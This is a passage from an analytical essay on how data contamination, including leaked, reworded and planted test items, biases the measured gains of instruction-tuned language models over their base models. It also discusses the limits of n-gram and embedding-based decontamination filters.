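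That argument has merit, but to support a claim of robustness, testers should report how much scores vary across the prompts that people would actually write. Tuned models are not uniformly robust. FLAN's zero-shot score on CB had a standard deviation of 14.7 points across ten templates, which fell to 4.4 with solved examples. Tk-Instruct's performance depends on the number of examples, and the JSON prompt appears to have lowered several large models' scores on school mathematics by about 30 points.

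The two readings need different comparisons. If the claim is that tuning made a model better at a task such as entailment, the relevant gain is the one that remains when both models get their best prompts and solved examples. Under those conditions, OPT-IML still shows a gain on RTE but not on Winogrande. If the claim is that tuning made the model easier to use, the right measure is an average over ordinary instructions, and the base model's poor handling of them is part of the result. The 25-point rise on FLAN's prompts is a gain of this second kind, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the model got better at entailment.

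## When instruction data contains the evaluation tasks

Holding a task out of tuning works only if the developer knows what the tuning data contains. For FLAN, that meant checking a list of 62 named datasets. Later developers merged whole collections of datasets, had stronger models write the answers, and gathered real users' conversations with chatbots. Any of these can bring an evaluation task into the tuning data without the developer noticing. The measured gain then includes the effect of training on that task.

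### How the tasks get in

A project may keep a dataset out of its own model's tuning but publish it with the rest, and a later collection may then include all of these datasets. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) states that both it and OPT-IML contain most of the tasks in earlier collections. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says the Flan collection includes all 62 original FLAN tasks and 26 more, the second version of Natural Instructions, data from T0, and examples with written-out reasoning. A model tuned on the whole collection has been trained on entailment, so an entailment test is not the cross-task test it was for FLAN.

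Merging instruction datasets also makes an evaluation task harder to remove. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of public instruction datasets, notes that two of the datasets it uses are also part of a third, the merged FLAN collection. A developer who mixes all three and deletes a task from one may leave a copy in another.

Test tasks can also enter instruction data through text generated by a stronger model. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, considered leaks in instruction data much rarer than leaks in pretraining data, because researchers usually document what they tune on. But they saw a risk in datasets used to train small models to imitate a closed model such as ChatGPT, if that model was trained on the tests. CodeAlpaca, for example, contains 20,000 coding instructions generated by an OpenAI model. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in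 *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found that it included reworded versions of 21 problems from the programming test HumanEval, or 12.8% of the test. One asks for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The OpenAI model may have been trained on HumanEval, but this is also a standard beginner's exercise, and in either case a model tuned on CodeAlpaca has been trained on a version of that test problem.

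A small share of contaminated examples in an instruction dataset can affect much of a small test. When Lambert and colleagues checked public data for Tülu 3, they found 70.7% of HumanEval's problems in the instruction dataset Evol CodeAlpaca, yet removing the overlapping examples shrank that dataset by only about 3.5%.

Chat logs are another source of contamination, because people paste test questions into chatbots and developers then train on the conversations. Lambert and colleagues found 10.3% of MMLU's test items in one public set of chats. They also removed the 5.4% of another set, WildChat, that overlapped with their safety tests.

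Researchers' own experiments may leak tests in the same way. Li and Flanigan point to FOMC, a dataset of US central bank communications. Its creators tested OpenAI's models on it before releasing it, and later OpenAI models did well on it even though their stated data cut-off was before its release. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI trained on the queries, but have no direct evidence. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends that if a company might train on what users send it, test data sent to one of its models should be treated as compromised for all of them. The paper also treats any model trained on another model's output as equally contaminated. These rules are precautions rather than measurements, since a student model is trained only on the answers its teacher happened to produce.

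Developers still find overlaps when they look for them. *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026), a paper on training one model to imitate another, reports 16 high-confidence matches between its training data and the mathematics test MATH-500, 96 with OlympiadBench, and none with five other tests.

### What each leak does to the measured gain

A leak biases the comparison with the base model only if it helps one model more than the other. Let $G$ be the gain without any leak, $q$ the share of test items that leaked, and $b$ and $t$ the accuracy that the leak adds on those items for the base model and the tuned model. The measured gain is

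$$\hat{G} = G + q\,(t - b)$$

If the items are only in the tuning data, the base model was never trained on them, so $b = 0$ and all of $qt$ counts as gain. If they are in the pretraining data, both models were trained on them, and the effect of the leak cancels only when $t = b$.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items with no leak, the base model would get 500 right and the tuned model 600, a gain of 10 percentage points. If 100 typical items leaked, the base model would have got 50 of them right without the leak, and the tuned model 60.

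| Where the 100 items leaked | Effect on those items | Base | Tuned | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 500 | 600 | 10.0 |
| Tuning data | Tuned model gets all 100 right | 500 | 640 | 14.0 |
| Pretraining data | Each model gets 20 more right | 520 | 620 | 10.0 |
| Pretraining data | Base gets 2 more right, tuned gets 30 more | 502 | 630 | 12.8 |
| Pretraining data | Both models get all 100 right | 550 | 640 | 9.0 |

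In the fourth case, the base model has stored many of the answers but seldom produces them when given the test's prompts. Tuning teaches it to answer the prompts, so it then produces the stored answers. The leak adds 2.8 points to the gain even though both models had seen the leaked answers. In the last case, both models remember all the leaked answers, and the leak hides part of the real gain because neither model can score above 100%.

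If the tester can identify the 100 items, dropping them gives the correct difference of 10 points in every row (450 against 540 out of 900). This doesn't work for task contamination, where the tuning data contains other examples of the task. Suppose those examples raise the tuned model's score from 600 to 630 across the whole test. The tester would find no leaked items to drop. The three extra points are a real improvement at the task, but they come from training on it, so they can't support a claim about new kinds of task.

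### Scores before and after the data cut-off

Li and Flanigan describe their 2023 study as the first systematic analysis of task contamination. They tested 12 models, five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and seven open ones, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset came out before the model's training data was collected, so the model could have trained on it. In the other 56, the dataset came out afterward.

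Models beat the majority baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, with and without solved examples in the prompt. To check whether newer datasets were just harder, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and looked at how well models trained specifically on each dataset did. Those scores had no relation to release year ($R^2 = 0.001$). That rules out a general rise in difficulty for trained models, but models working from a prompt may still find newer datasets harder, because some, such as NLI4Wills, on legal wills, and NewsMet, on metaphors in headlines, may be less like anything on the web. Li and Flanigan describe the date method as having "high recall, but low precision", meaning that it rarely misses contamination but can also give a positive result for other reasons.

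They had more direct evidence for Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other groups made by tuning Meta's LLaMA on OpenAI models' outputs. Both tuning sets were small enough to search for examples of each task and check the matches by hand. Li and Flanigan then compared each model with LLaMA. Grouping their 32 results by what the search found gives:

| Task examples in the tuning data | Results | Improved on LLaMA | Average change |
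|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 5 | 5 | +10.0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | −5.4 |
| None found | 18 | 4 | −2.3 |
| No pattern to search for | 8 | 7 | +6.5 |

The pattern fits task contamination because scores rose in every case with several examples and mostly fell where the search found none. But the counts are tiny. Alpaca's data had only eight examples from SST-2, a film-review dataset, and its score on SST-2 rose by 14.6 points. These examples are unlikely to have taught the model to recognise a bad review, though they may have taught it which words to answer with. The largest rise was 24.2 points, for Alpaca on CREPE, even though the search found no CREPE examples in its data.

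The five cases are also not independent. Three are Vicuna's results on RTE, WNLI and QNLI, which all test whether a model can tell if one text follows from or answers another. The search found 33 examples for each of RTE and WNLI, probably the same ones. Vicuna's score on CB, another entailment test, fell by 23.2 points.

The search could also miss examples. As a second method, Li and Flanigan asked models to write examples of a task. Vicuna produced examples for two news-sentiment datasets where the search had no pattern to match. Alpaca produced none for SST-2, although its tuning data contained some.

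Their most striking result is that, among 51 pairs with no sign of contamination, the model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one. They selected these pairs by taking the 56 in which the dataset was newer than the training data and removing five in which the model could still write examples of the task. By the dates in their paper, however, 31 of the 51 pairs involve base models, which can't follow a request to write examples, so asking for examples could not have revealed contamination in them. All 12 models also date from early 2023 or before, so the result is a reason to read scores from that period with caution, but it is little evidence of what current models can do on a new task.

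Li and Flanigan used a different test for Spider, the database-query task. They asked each model for a query without describing the database, and counted the outputs that exactly matched the dataset's queries. A model shouldn't be able to produce the names of tables it has never seen. They then added the database description and measured how many queries worked. Models with more exact matches also had higher accuracy. The text gives the correlation as $R = 0.88$, but a figure caption gives $R^2 = 0.88$, which would mean a correlation of about 0.94.

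Li and Flanigan call this correlation strong evidence that contamination raised the scores, but a stronger model is likely both to memorise more and to write better queries. A model can also guess some names, since a question about singers suggests a table called "singer". The matches make it likely that some models had seen Spider, but the correlation can't show how much that helped, and Li and Flanigan acknowledge that they could not determine the size of the effect.

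### What FLAN's and T0's developers checked

FLAN's and T0's developers had an advantage over outside researchers because they could search their own pretraining data. Following the GPT-3 paper's procedure, Wei and colleagues marked a test example as "dirty" if about 13 consecutive words in it also appeared in the pretraining text, then compared FLAN's score on the clean examples with its score on all examples.

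| Dataset | Clean examples | Score on all | Score on clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, first part | 14 of 1,000 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| PIQA | 896 of 1,838 | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| HellaSwag | 6,578 of 10,042 | 28.5 | 28.7 |
| RTE | 183 of 277 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| BoolQ | 2,515 of 3,270 | 76.5 | 76.3 |

Wei and colleagues found no tendency for clean scores to be lower and concluded that overlap had not substantially changed the results. Many matches were harmless. In the first part of ANLI, 97.3% of the overlaps were in the background passage, which came from Wikipedia, and the model still had to judge a new sentence against it. They flagged two text-continuation datasets, PIQA and ReCoRD, where the clean score was more than 1% lower in relative terms. In PIQA, 93 examples had overlaps in both the problem and its solution.

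The check is less sensitive than it looks, because the full set includes the clean examples. If a share $d$ of the examples is dirty, then

$$\text{score on all} - \text{score on clean} = d \times (\text{score on dirty} - \text{score on clean})$$

On COPA, 9 of 100 examples were dirty, so the model would have to score 11 points higher on those nine to raise the full score by one point. The check also used only one prompt per dataset, and some of these prompts worked badly. FLAN averages 80.9 on PIQA in the main results but scored 23.7 here, where guessing would give 50. Comparing two scores this low gives little evidence about the result that the paper reports.

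A bigger limitation is that Wei and colleagues checked only FLAN's score, not its gain over LaMDA-PT. To find out whether a leak had inflated the gain, they would have needed to score LaMDA-PT on the same clean examples and compare the gain there with the gain on the full dataset. FLAN's clean and full scores could be almost identical even on a dataset where the leak changed LaMDA-PT's score.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* describes a search of T0's pretraining corpus for 16-token pieces of the held-out tests. T0's developers read the matches and, for entailment tasks, counted premises and hypotheses separately. Premises often come from the web, so a matching premise means little if the hypothesis is new. Only 6 of 1,000 ANLI hypotheses appeared in the corpus. For RTE, 156 of 3,000 did, and most of those were short facts such as "Paris is the capital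 of France".

Of 10,000 HellaSwag items, 912 matched text in the corpus. The passages come from web pages, so the right ending may appear in the corpus directly after the text the model has to continue. T0's developers reported the matches but didn't rescore the models without those items. T0 gained only about six points on HellaSwag, though, so there was little improvement for a leak to explain.

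### Strong and weak contamination

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) evaluated 30 models on a common set of tests and listed the known evidence that each model had trained on them. They used a broader definition of contamination, which covers any model that has seen data from the same distribution as the test, even if it saw none of the test items and even if its developers deliberately trained it on such data. Their concern is whether the score can still support a claim about few-shot ability. They call contamination *strong* if the exposure was extensive and *weak* if the model saw only a marginal fraction of such data.

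Among tuned models, HELM labelled T0++ as strongly contaminated on six tests: BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the film-review dataset IMDB, and two news summarisation datasets. It gave four of OpenAI's instruction-tuned text models a weak contamination label on a different set of six that also included BoolQ, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. HELM based the weak labels on what the GPT-3 paper reported about GPT-3's pretraining data, and extended them to models built from GPT-3.

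HELM's contamination labels describe how much evaluation data a model saw, which doesn't determine the bias in a comparison with its base model. T0++ was tuned on BoolQ, and HELM lists no contamination for T5, the model family it came from, so any benefit from seeing BoolQ counts entirely towards the measured gain from tuning. OpenAI's tuned models have the same weak label as GPT-3, so any benefit may cancel out in the comparison, or it may appear only after tuning. HELM's list also contains no evidence about OpenAI's tuning data. A weak label therefore indicates a minimum level of contamination, and a missing label means only that nobody had published evidence of any.

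### Test items planted on purpose

Experimenters can find out what a score would have been without a leak by creating the leak themselves, which searches and dates can't show. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes tuning a model directly on the test, which it calls "cheating", from putting the test into pretraining data and then tuning on clean examples. The second design shows whether a leak shared by the pretrained and tuned models cancels out when their scores are compared.

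Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, used the second design with current training methods. They pretrained four base models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion) on 25 billion more tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They did this twice for each model, once with clean data and once with five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP (short programming problems) scattered through the first 2 billion tokens.

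They then trained each version further on clean examples, in one of two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the method behind instruction tuning, the model learned from worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 attempts at each problem and was rewarded for correct answers and the right format. All tests were zero-shot and used the same wording as the planted copies.

The contaminated model's score jumped right after the leak. After another 23 billion tokens of training, its lead over the clean model had almost disappeared, but further training on clean examples brought the lead back. That lead was above 2 points for every model and method reported on both tests, except for the smallest Qwen model after supervised tuning on GSM8K, and was about 4 points at most.

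These leads translate directly into bias in the measured gain. Let $B$ and $T$ be the clean model's scores before and after tuning, and $B_c$ and $T_c$ the contaminated model's. Then

$$(T_c - B_c) - (T - B) = (T_c - T) - (B_c - B)$$

The extra gain that the leak adds to a comparison between base and tuned models equals the lead after tuning minus the lead before it, or roughly 2 to 4 points minus zero. This is the fourth case in the invented example, where a leak in the shared pretraining data barely helps the base model but inflates the gain. The effect is small given that the entire test was leaked five times over. If it were proportional to the share of items leaked, leaking a tenth of the test would add less than half a point.

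Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested whether the contaminated models' lead extended to problems they had not planted, using GSMPlus, which alters GSM8K's problems, and HumanEval for programming. After supervised tuning, the lead grew on the planted tests but not on the others, as one would expect if the models were recalling answers. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also led on the unplanted tests, though by less, so part of the benefit may be real skill. On the mathematics tests, the part of the lead that didn't carry over grew with model size after supervised tuning and shrank with model size after reinforcement learning. This trend is tentative because the study covered only two sizes in each of two model families.

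Taken individually, most leads of 2 to 4 points are not clearly different from zero. The paper's error bars treat the two scores as independent, which gives a margin of 3.8 points either way for a model that solves about half of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The evidence is mainly that the leads are all in the same direction. The margins also leave out variation between training runs, which the 2024 taxonomy study reduced by averaging over three runs.

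Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment is narrower than ordinary instruction tuning because they tuned on GSM8K's own training examples, which is about the best way to make a model recall leaked test examples. Tuning on hundreds of other tasks might make it recall less. The timing of the leak probably matters too. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English-French models, reports that leaking whole test sets late in training substantially affected final scores.

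The main lesson for the FLAN and T0 checks is that a leak with no visible effect on the base model can still affect scores after tuning. For example, T5+LM scored near chance on HellaSwag, but it may still have stored some of the 912 matching items.

### What "zero-shot" can still mean

None of these leaks changes the prompt, so a test without solved examples is always zero-shot in Brown and colleagues' sense. The leaks differ in whether the task was still absent from tuning, and whether it was absent from all training, as Li and Flanigan's strict sense requires:

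| What leaked | Absent from tuning? | Absent from all training? | What a gain over the base model can still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passages without answers, in pretraining | Yes | Yes | Improvement on a new task, though some background text is familiar |
| Other examples of the task, in pretraining | Yes | No | Improvement from tuning on other tasks, which may include better use of earlier practice |
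| Test items with answers, in pretraining | Yes | No | The same, plus any recall that tuning has brought out |
| Other examples of the task, in tuning data | No | No | Improvement on new items of a practised task |
| Test items with answers, in tuning data | No | No | The same, but only on items that did not leak |

The first row follows Li and Flanigan's definition, which requires the model to have seen the input together with its answer. ANLI's Wikipedia passages are an example. The fourth row is the supervised or cross-dataset setting, depending on which dataset the examples came from.

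Most developers can search their tuning data but have only partial knowledge of the pretraining corpus, especially when they start from another company's base model. They can report that the prompt contained no solved examples and that they found no examples of the task in the tuning data. To claim that the model never saw examples of the task in training, they would also need evidence about the pretraining data.

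## Why overlap filters miss reworded test items

Developers who search their training data for test items mostly look for shared runs of words. This search finds copies efficiently, even in trillions of tokens. But it can miss a *semantic duplicate*, a training example that poses the same problem as a test item in different words, because the two may share no run of words.

### How an overlap filter works

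An overlap filter usually begins by lowercasing the test items and removing their punctuation, so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. It then indexes every run of *n* consecutive tokens in each item (its *n-grams*). It splits the training documents into n-grams in the same way and looks these up in the index. If a document contains enough of a test item's n-grams, the developer deletes the document.

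Suppose a test contains this invented item:

> A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and 9 loaves each afternoon. How many loaves does the baker sell in a week?

Counting each word or number as a token, the item has 22 tokens and 15 different 8-grams. The training data contains an altered copy and a problem about melons:

> A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and 7 loaves each afternoon. How many loaves does the baker sell in a week?

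> Every day, a stall sells 12 melons before noon and 9 after. How many is that over seven days?

The altered copy shares seven 8-grams with the test item, so the filter catches it even though its answer is different. The melon problem needs the same calculation as the test item, 21 times 7, but the filter misses it because the longest run of words they share is two. Shorter n-grams would not help, because a filter that matched on "how many" would delete a large part of any training set.

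Tülu 3's developers used 8-grams and measured how much of a test item $e$ a training example $d$ covers:

$$\text{coverage}(e,d) = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } e \text{ that lie in an 8-gram shared with } d}{\text{number of tokens in } e}$$

Coverage above 50% counted as a match, so the filter would catch the altered baker problem, which covers 21 of the 22 tokens, but miss the melon problem, which covers none. The comparison used only prompts, because developers often replace the answers in a dataset with new ones from another model.

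The Tulu 3 team called a dataset contaminated if it matched more than 2% of the items in any one test, so a dataset with three of HumanEval's 164 problems would pass. They dropped every dataset that was contaminated with their unseen suite. If a dataset was contaminated only with development tests, they dropped it when the model did about as well without it, and otherwise deleted just the matching examples.

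### Olmo 3's filters

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The team built a more elaborate filter for *midtraining*, a 100-billion-token stage that follows the main pretraining and uses more carefully chosen data. They focused on this stage, and a later one that drew on the same data, because earlier work suggested that models memorise most near the end of training.

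This filter samples n-grams from a document at intervals. When it finds one that also occurs in a test item, it extends the match in both directions until it has met 11 n-grams that don't match. It then computes

$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \text{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \text{idf}(y)}$$

where $U_t$ and $U_e$ are the sets of n-grams in the training passage and the test item, and $\text{idf}$ gives rarer n-grams more weight. For an item with a question, an answer and a background passage, the default weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The low weight on passages reduces false alarms like the harmless Wikipedia matches that FLAN's developers found in ANLI.

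Ettinger and colleagues repeated midtraining on the unfiltered data to see what the filter changed. Contamination had substantially raised some scores, including those on DROP and SQuAD, which test reading comprehension, but made no difference to others. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on filtered data scored higher on it, perhaps because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

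The DROP result has two possible explanations. The filter removed test items whose answers the model could have memorised, but it also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's training examples, which would have given the model a great deal of practice. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't separate these explanations.

For instruction tuning and the stages after it, Olmo 3's developers reused Tülu 3's procedure, adding rules to ignore stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that even exact copies got through, including at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since fixed this.

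### Current practice

Word matching is still the usual filtering method. Spiesberger and colleagues list the filters that developers disclosed for nine models or model families, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named compares strings of text, and where they gave an n-gram length, it was 10 to 20 tokens. Only Gemini 2.5's developers mentioned a check based on meaning, but they did not explain how it worked.

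More recent projects use similar tools. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, describes an 8-gram search for items from 208 benchmarks and the removal of matches for the 18 benchmarks with reported results. It states that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. This limitation matters more for *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes training data translated into 36 languages and warns that translated test items can evade text matching and still inflate scores.

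These projects report very low contamination, but they measure it as a share of documents. In *FLUX* (2026), which uses Olmo 3's midtraining filter, 243 of about 62 million documents matched a test. Of those, 117 accounted for 322 contaminated MMLU items, about 2% of the test's roughly 14,000 questions. A developer estimating how far a score might be wrong needs the share of test items that were contaminated.

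### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Tülu 3's developers had tried embeddings too, but found it hard to tell real paraphrases from texts on the same topic. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to shortlist pairs, then had a language model judge each one.

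They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. For each test item, they took 100 matches from each of five datasets, all within the top 0.1% by similarity. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each pair was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to check the pairs Flash had flagged.

They count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the example is a more general problem. One item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. The search matched it with a standard exercise, which is to find the largest sum of consecutive elements in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the solution to the list exercise also solves the string problem.

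By this definition, every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the share that each filter removed:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's, which matches strings of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
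| GPT-3's, which matches 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All seven methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages probably understate how much the filters catch in practice. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered much of this data against their own tests, including a version of MBPP, so most of the copies that word matching could catch were gone before the search began. The table still shows that a great deal of test material remains after filtering.

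Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some true duplicates and they searched only 1% of the pretraining data, but false positives could make the figures too high. The CodeForces search covered up to 234,000 pairs (468 problems, five datasets, 100 matches each) and confirmed 1,150. A false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce about that many even if there were no duplicates, and their hand check of 190 pairs from both tests is too small to rule out such a rate. The second judge and the steep rise in the duplicate rate with similarity, from near zero to between 60% and 85%, make that many errors less likely. The MBPP result is less vulnerable to false positives because the judge accepted about 40% of the pairs sampled.

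Whether most of these duplicates are contamination is also debatable. In 63.2% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the problem statements differ and only the algorithm is the same. Some matches are basic knowledge, such as a line of code for the volume of a sphere. A programmer who has solved hundreds of textbook exercises has also practised most of MBPP without cheating. Such duplicates are closer to task contamination than to leaked test items. They still matter for a claim about new tasks, because a high score on MBPP partly reflects practice on the same problems.

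### Tuning on half of a test

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three tests in half. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on copies or rewordings of one half, with worked answers, then tested it on the original items from both halves. They also gave it a *control benchmark*, a different test of a similar ability, to see how far any gain extended.

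MuSR's murder mysteries are long stories in which the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty. A program generates each story from a tree of facts, so the experimenters could write a new story from the same tree, or change the evidence about the innocent suspect as well. They changed ZebraLogic's puzzles by paraphrasing them, shuffling the clues or replacing one category with another, such as colours with shapes.

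| Test and tuning data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No tuning | | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New stories from the same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| New stories, innocent suspect's evidence changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No tuning | | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
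| Rewordings | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No tuning | | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |

On MuSR, the model's score rose by 20 points or more on the half it had never trained on, as much as on the duplicated half, while the control stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization*, meaning a gain that extends to new items from the same test but not to a related test.

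For an item in the other half, the tuning data contained other problems from the same benchmark but no duplicate of the item itself, which makes this the supervised setting. The difference between the halves is the extra benefit of training on an item's own duplicate. On MuSR that difference is less than a point in either direction, so practice with this kind of mystery explains the gain, and training on a reworded copy of a particular item hardly matters. A run tuned on new mysteries that duplicate no test item would confirm this, but Spiesberger and colleagues don't report one. They did tune on the texts in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to MuSR, which barely changed the score. Those texts included nothing like a MuSR problem, so this result rules out an effect of topic but not of practice.

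The worked answers also contributed. They came from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR. When GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, wrote them instead, the tuned model reached only 81% to 83%. In both cases the tuned model scored a few points below its teacher, as we would expect if it had learned the teacher's way of working through a mystery.

MBPP doesn't fit the pattern. Training on exact copies raised scores mainly on the copied items, which looks like memorisation. Training on rewordings raised scores on the other half of MBPP by 7 points and on HumanEval by almost 12, so the benefit extended to a related test. The solutions paired with the rewordings may have caused this, because the experimenters asked for different algorithms from the original ones and for a comment explaining each line of code. The size of the HumanEval gain is uncertain because each score has a standard error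 of nearly 4 points.

On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised scores on both halves of the test, but training on reworded copies did not, and the heaviest rewording lowered both scores by almost 9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the test. The model's earlier training had also included about half of the original puzzles, so many items in the "other half" were not new to it.

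### A more realistic dose

The training data in those runs consisted almost entirely of duplicates. Another experiment, on MuSR, started from base models and mixed the duplicates into ordinary instruction data, so it most closely resembles a comparison between a base model and its tuned version.

To choose a dose, Spiesberger and colleagues went back to MBPP. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item. They gave 125 MuSR items four rewordings each, and put these 500 examples into a tuning set of 10,000. A clean version had no duplicates, and another had exact copies. After ten passes through the data, the scores on the other 125 items were:

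| Base model | Before tuning | Clean data | With rewordings | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The rewordings added 10 to 11 points compared with clean data. For Qwen3 8B, the measured gain from instruction tuning would be 7.8 points with clean data and 17.7 with rewordings. An evaluator who used an overlap filter and held out these 125 items would see no sign of the problem.

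The experiment may have used more duplicates than models usually see in training. If the rate of 4 in 10,000 applied to each of the 257 MBPP problems in the test set, their duplicates would make up a tenth of Olmo 3's training examples, unless many examples duplicate several problems at once. MBPP consists of common exercises, whereas Olmo 3's post-training data and the pretraining sample contained no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows how much scores could rise on a benchmark as widely practised as MBPP, and does not estimate the error in published MuSR scores.

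The models also started near 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how to approach the test, which a stronger model might not need. For Olmo 3, the effect appeared late. The clean run was slightly ahead after five passes, and part of the final gap arose because the clean run's score then fell from 57.4 to 51.0. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is unknown. The experimenters couldn't inspect Qwen's pretraining data, but any earlier exposure would have affected the clean and contaminated runs alike.

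### What this means for held-out examples

In the supervised setting, a developer can hold out every test item, keep the tuning data free of copies and still measure a large gain that does not extend beyond the benchmark. OPT-IML's 65-point zero-shot gain on Spider came in this setting, and only a different database test could show whether the model became better at writing queries in general.

Failing to filter out reworded test items seems to matter little for a product whose users bring familiar problems. If developers can train a model on every common kind of problem, those users will get good answers whether or not the model generalises far. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this argument but ask developers to say openly that they are no longer testing on unfamiliar problems. The argument doesn't support the claim that instruction tuning prepares a model for kinds of task it hasn't been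 trained on.

### Filtering by meaning

An obvious remedy is a filter that recognises duplicates whatever their wording. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two small filters of this kind on their judge's labels. On a validation set, the MBPP filter found 125 of the 140 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 other pairs.

Duplicates are much rarer in a whole training set. If 4 in every 10,000 examples duplicated a given test item, a filter with the same error rates would correctly flag about 4 examples and wrongly flag about 71. The filter would therefore have to work from a shortlist of similar texts, as the original search did. Even with a perfect filter, the developer would have to choose what to remove, because removing everything that teaches the solution to an MBPP problem means removing much of an introductory programming course.

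### New and private test items

Evaluators can instead write items after the training data was collected, or keep them private. GSM1k, a 2024 set of newly written school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K, is an early example. Mathematics competitions now provide new problems every year. Ettinger and colleagues tested ten models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American school competition, and all ten scored lower on the 2025 set. The table shows four of them:

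| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 80.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.8 | 70.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 70.3 | 56.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, before that year's AIME, and its score fell the most of the ten models between the 2024 and 2025 problems. A leak of the 2024 problems could explain this, but the 2025 problems may also have been harder. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the drop. Models released later in 2025 may have seen the 2025 problems in training.

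New test items don't rule out earlier practice with the task. Olmo 3 Think's tuning data included about 750,000 mathematics examples from one source alone, many of them repeated prompts with different solutions. Competition mathematics is therefore familiar to such a model even when the AIME problems are new. Private items have the same limitation, and they stay private only until someone sends them to a company that might train on them.

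Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that developers refresh continuously or sample from a growing pool. Their own MuSR result shows that this may do little to prevent shallow generalization. MuSR's program can generate new mysteries indefinitely, but a model tuned on some of its mysteries gained 20 points on others. Refreshing a test protects against memorised answers, but developers also have to change the form of the problems to measure broader ability.

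### Invented tasks

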